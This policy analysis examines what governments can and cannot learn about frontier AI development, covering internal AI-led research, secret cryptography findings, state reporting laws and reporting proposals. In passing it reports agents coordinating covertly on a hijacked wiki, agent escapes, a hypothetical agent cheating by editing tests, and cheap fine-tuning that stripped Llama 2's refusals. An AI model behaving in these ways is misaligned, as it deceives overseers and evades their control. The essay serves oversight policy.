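IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how much of each kind of task AI was doing, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise. None of the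 work reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

The estimate depends on a model's ratings of its own role, and outsiders can't repeat it without Anthropic's private records. It also doesn't show how much faster the research went. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, the research would have gone only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the other tasks would add to that speedup. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

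No public body seems to have been able to find the 26% figure on its own. The OECD's incident monitor collects news stories, and there were none to collect until Anthropic published the figure. A survey of firms would have recorded the same thing in February and August, that Anthropic used AI. A safety institute can test how well Claude does research tasks, but the score doesn't show how many of those tasks Anthropic gives it. The EU AI Office came closest, because it has been able to demand information since 2 August, but it would have had to think to ask for the figure, and the answer would still have been the company's own measurement. When the British institute warned the Prime Minister in late November that companies were using AI to build their next models, Anthropic's estimate had been public for ten weeks.

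The same disclosure included rare data on near misses. AI agents made over a billion decisions on Anthropic's systems in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions. Many of these may have been harmless mistakes, but no public incident database could have counted them.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company invited outside experts from METR that autumn to study its internal data for about 11 weeks and interview its staff. METR estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason.

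Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the assessors had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. That is much better than publishing nothing, but a regulator who wanted to know exactly what had sped up would have to ask Anthropic.

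### Findings that governments keep confidential

Evidence of the cryptographic weaknesses that became public in December 2026 seems to have reached one government quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

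*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a fuller account but names no sources. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to officials since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

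Different people learned different parts of this at different times:

| Who | When they learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre | From the summer, according to VandeHei | How fast the companies were progressing, and that they might be able to break encryption |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | By 3 December, through classified channels | That the discovery was new and valid, and presumably which algorithms it affected |
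| Anyone who read the US agencies' notices | 2 December | That AI companies had made discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that sensitive networks should switch to post-quantum cryptography faster |
| Anyone who read the companies' statement | 5 December | That Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses in tests of unreleased models |

No public statement shows that the EU AI Office, ENISA or any country's bank regulator heard about the weaknesses before 2 December, although some may have been told in confidence. A bank regulator could work out from the notices that the weaknesses were in the older systems that the post-quantum standards replace, but not how serious they were or which systems to replace first.

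The notice was also easy to misread because Anthropic had published research two days earlier on a theoretical attack against some of the newer kind of cryptography. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, writes that the NSA left it unclear whether the notice and the research were connected. The British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the next day that they weren't, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

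Outsiders cannot calculate the reporting lag because the companies are withholding their exact discovery dates, as well as their methods. If the talks began in the summer, the public warning came three to six months later.

Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend, since they would help attackers. Anthropic had been open about earlier findings that affected no system in use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES.

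Months of silence about the need to act are harder to defend. The replacement standards already existed, so officials could tell a bank to switch without explaining how the weakness worked, which is roughly what they did in December. Delay also does harm that a later repair can't undo, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. But foreign intelligence services can infer from even a bare warning that there is something to find, and VandeHei reports that American officials feared China would steal the companies' work. These are good reasons for a short delay and for telling other regulators privately, but weaker reasons for not telling them at all.

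The US government also has a standing process for assessing models, and it keeps the results secret. Under the president's June 2026 order, the NSA uses a classified set of tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Just Security, and may share its assessments with developers and researchers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, says that officials reportedly completed the rules for this process in August but didn't publish them. It adds that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed.

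VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, American officials have judged some models too dangerous to release as planned, and foreign regulators don't know which ones or why. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the unpublished rules stop companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would matter a great deal to the British institute.

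### Groups of agents

Some behaviour appears only when many AI agents interact, so an institute that tests one agent alone can't observe it. The Next Web, for instance, described OpenAI agents that passed messages to one another on a hijacked German wiki for two months.

A team of agents can also magnify a small fault in one of them. In an invented example, an agent working alone cheats on 2% of its tasks, perhaps by editing a program's test instead of fixing the program. A tester who runs it on a few tasks will probably see no cheating. But if 50 such agents each do one task independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%. If that agent's work were accepted and the others then copied it, the company using the team could receive a lot of worthless work.

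Companies can limit the damage by keeping their agents apart or checking results carefully. But a low rate of cheating in one agent is poor evidence about how a team of agents will behave, and most scores that safety institutes publish still come from a model or agent working alone. So far, most evidence about groups of agents in real use has come from accidents like the one on the wiki.

### Downloadable models that users alter

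An institute that tests an open-weight model tests the version the developer released. Anyone who downloads it can train it further and end up with a model that behaves quite differently.

In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish largely undid the training that Meta had given Llama 2-Chat to refuse harmful requests. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of new ones. Doing this to the largest version cost under $200 and took a single graphics chip. The modified model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities.

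No regulator would have heard of the three researchers' $200 change to Meta's 70-billion-parameter model if they hadn't published it. Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Meta trained this model on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.8 × 10²³. At $2 an hour, $200 buys 100 hours on a chip that can do at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁰ operations in all. The change therefore used less than 1/2,000 of the computing needed to reach the threshold.

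That experiment removed refusals and added no skills. But further training can also restore dangerous knowledge that a developer left out, as the British institute found with biology. A test result for an open-weight model can therefore become outdated without any announcement.

### Tests that reveal less as models change

A public body can also run the right test on the right model and learn less from it than it used to. One cause is saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Another is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the British institute reported in December 2026. An official who reads the same kind of report two years in a row may therefore get weaker evidence the second time, even if the testing was just as careful.

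### What California and New York require

Two American states have passed laws that require developers to report some of the information that only they can see. The main requirements of California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| What the company reports | To whom | When | Does the public see it? |
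|---|---|---|---|
| Its framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks | Everyone, on its website | Yearly review; important changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
| A description of each new or substantially changed model, with summaries of its risk assessments | Everyone, on its website | By the model's release | Yes, with redactions |
| Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | No |
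| Critical safety incidents | The same office; if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, also an appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 15 days to the office; within 24 hours to the other authority | Only as anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 |

The duty to report on internal use comes closest to filling the first gap. A quarterly schedule is also fairly good because three months is slightly shorter than METR's latest doubling time.

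But the law requires companies to report on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies don't have to report how much of their research AI is doing, so one where that share had risen from 1% to 26% could truthfully report that it had found no catastrophic risk and leave the share out.

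The definition of an incident is narrow too. Loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer counts even without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The agents' escapes in the summer of 2026 could therefore fall outside the law. A weakness in cryptography that a model finds during a test isn't an incident either. The company may also redact its public reports to protect national security.

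New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it resembles California's law in most respects and applies to companies of similar size. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department supervises banks and insurers, so a report about hacking may reach financial supervisors more directly than one sent to California's emergency office. The office will also publish a yearly report. Neither law requires developers to report on what happens when customers run hundreds of agents together, or would cover a hobbyist who altered a downloaded model.

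### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know what their company left out of a report. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. New York's act apparently has no such provisions of its own.

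OpenAI staff have had reason to fear speaking out. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. It leaves out contractors, who aren't employees, and most engineers, who don't have safety jobs. An engineer who noticed that Claude was suddenly doing a quarter of the research would also have struggled to call this a specific danger or a breach of the law. Whistleblowers are more useful for exposing a false or misleading report than for pointing out a trend that nobody is hiding illegally. They would have added little in the cryptography case, because US officials already knew, and an employee who told the press might have helped attackers.

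### Proposals for reporting to governments

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader scheme that divides information by who should receive it. Only governments would get details of current and planned training runs, which are commercially sensitive. Information about dangerous capabilities, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that share their own.

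This would cover more than the state laws do. A developer would report that its model had learned to find weaknesses in cryptography even if nobody had been harmed. The 20,000 actions that Anthropic's monitor blocked might count as near misses. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies receive the reports in their own fields, so that the findings reach more than one ministry.

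The early British proposal from GovAI was more modest. Developers would report before training, at intervals during it, and before and after release, ideally with a month's notice of both training and release. A small government team would turn the reports into recommendations for regulators and security advisers. The notice before training would be useful for models that a company never sells, since reporting triggered only by release might miss them.

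The most serious objection is that the information could leak. A government office holding details of every leading model is an attractive target, and a leak could help criminals and rival companies. GovAI proposes letting only a few trusted officials read the full reports and agreeing in advance how widely each fact may be shared. Kolt and colleagues list the ability to protect sensitive information first among the qualities a recipient needs.

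The secret also isn't necessarily safe with the labs. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. In the cryptography case, officials seem to have kept the details secret for months, which is some evidence that government can keep such secrets. But the NSA is unusually good at this, and a state emergency office or a water regulator may not be. For those bodies, a one-page warning that leaves out the method is safer than the full report.

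The work involved is a weaker objection. GovAI thought the British pilot would need one policy manager and two experts, and developers would mostly be sharing results from tests they already run. The burden grows when a company has to report the same information to California, New York, Brussels and Washington in four formats. GovAI warned early that duplicate requests could reduce the quality of what companies share. The obvious answer is for governments to accept one another's forms.

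Reporting could also discourage companies from looking for dangers, because a company that doesn't test whether its models can hack has no results to report. GovAI suggested giving companies assurances about how officials would use the results, perhaps including protection from liability. Regulators could also require the tests as well as the reports, as the EU does for the most advanced models.

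The best-supported complaint is that reports will be too general to use. Companies describe their procedures at length but redact the numbers, and the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their agents insufficient. A government could address this by asking every developer for the same few figures each quarter, such as the share of research that AI leads and its best internal model's scores on an agreed set of tasks.

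Companies have begun to release such figures. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, following OpenAI's example a month earlier, and remarked that developers rarely share this kind of data. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training, and it helps forecast how strong the model will be. A regulator with current figures could anticipate an unusually large improvement before there was a finished product to test. But the regulator would still need test scores, because loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve problems.

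### Gaps that developers cannot report on

Developers can't report on copies of their models that strangers have altered, but an institute can estimate the danger by making its own altered copy. Before OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it was still weaker than the company's closed model o3. A safety institute could repeat this test with any important open-weight model in the weeks after its release, and again when better training methods appear. Regulators would then have a better idea of what criminals' private copies could do, even though the institute wouldn't find those copies.

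Teams of agents need a similar test. If an institute ran 200 agents together and gave each one the 2.5 million tokens allowed in the British time horizon tests, one run would use 500 million tokens. That is five times the highest limit the British institute has reported for a single attempt, but probably affordable for a body with £66 million a year. Arranging the agents as real companies do would be harder, because each company knows only its own arrangement. Regulators would have to get that information from the banks, hospitals and software firms that run the agents, but the state laws place their reporting duties on the developers.
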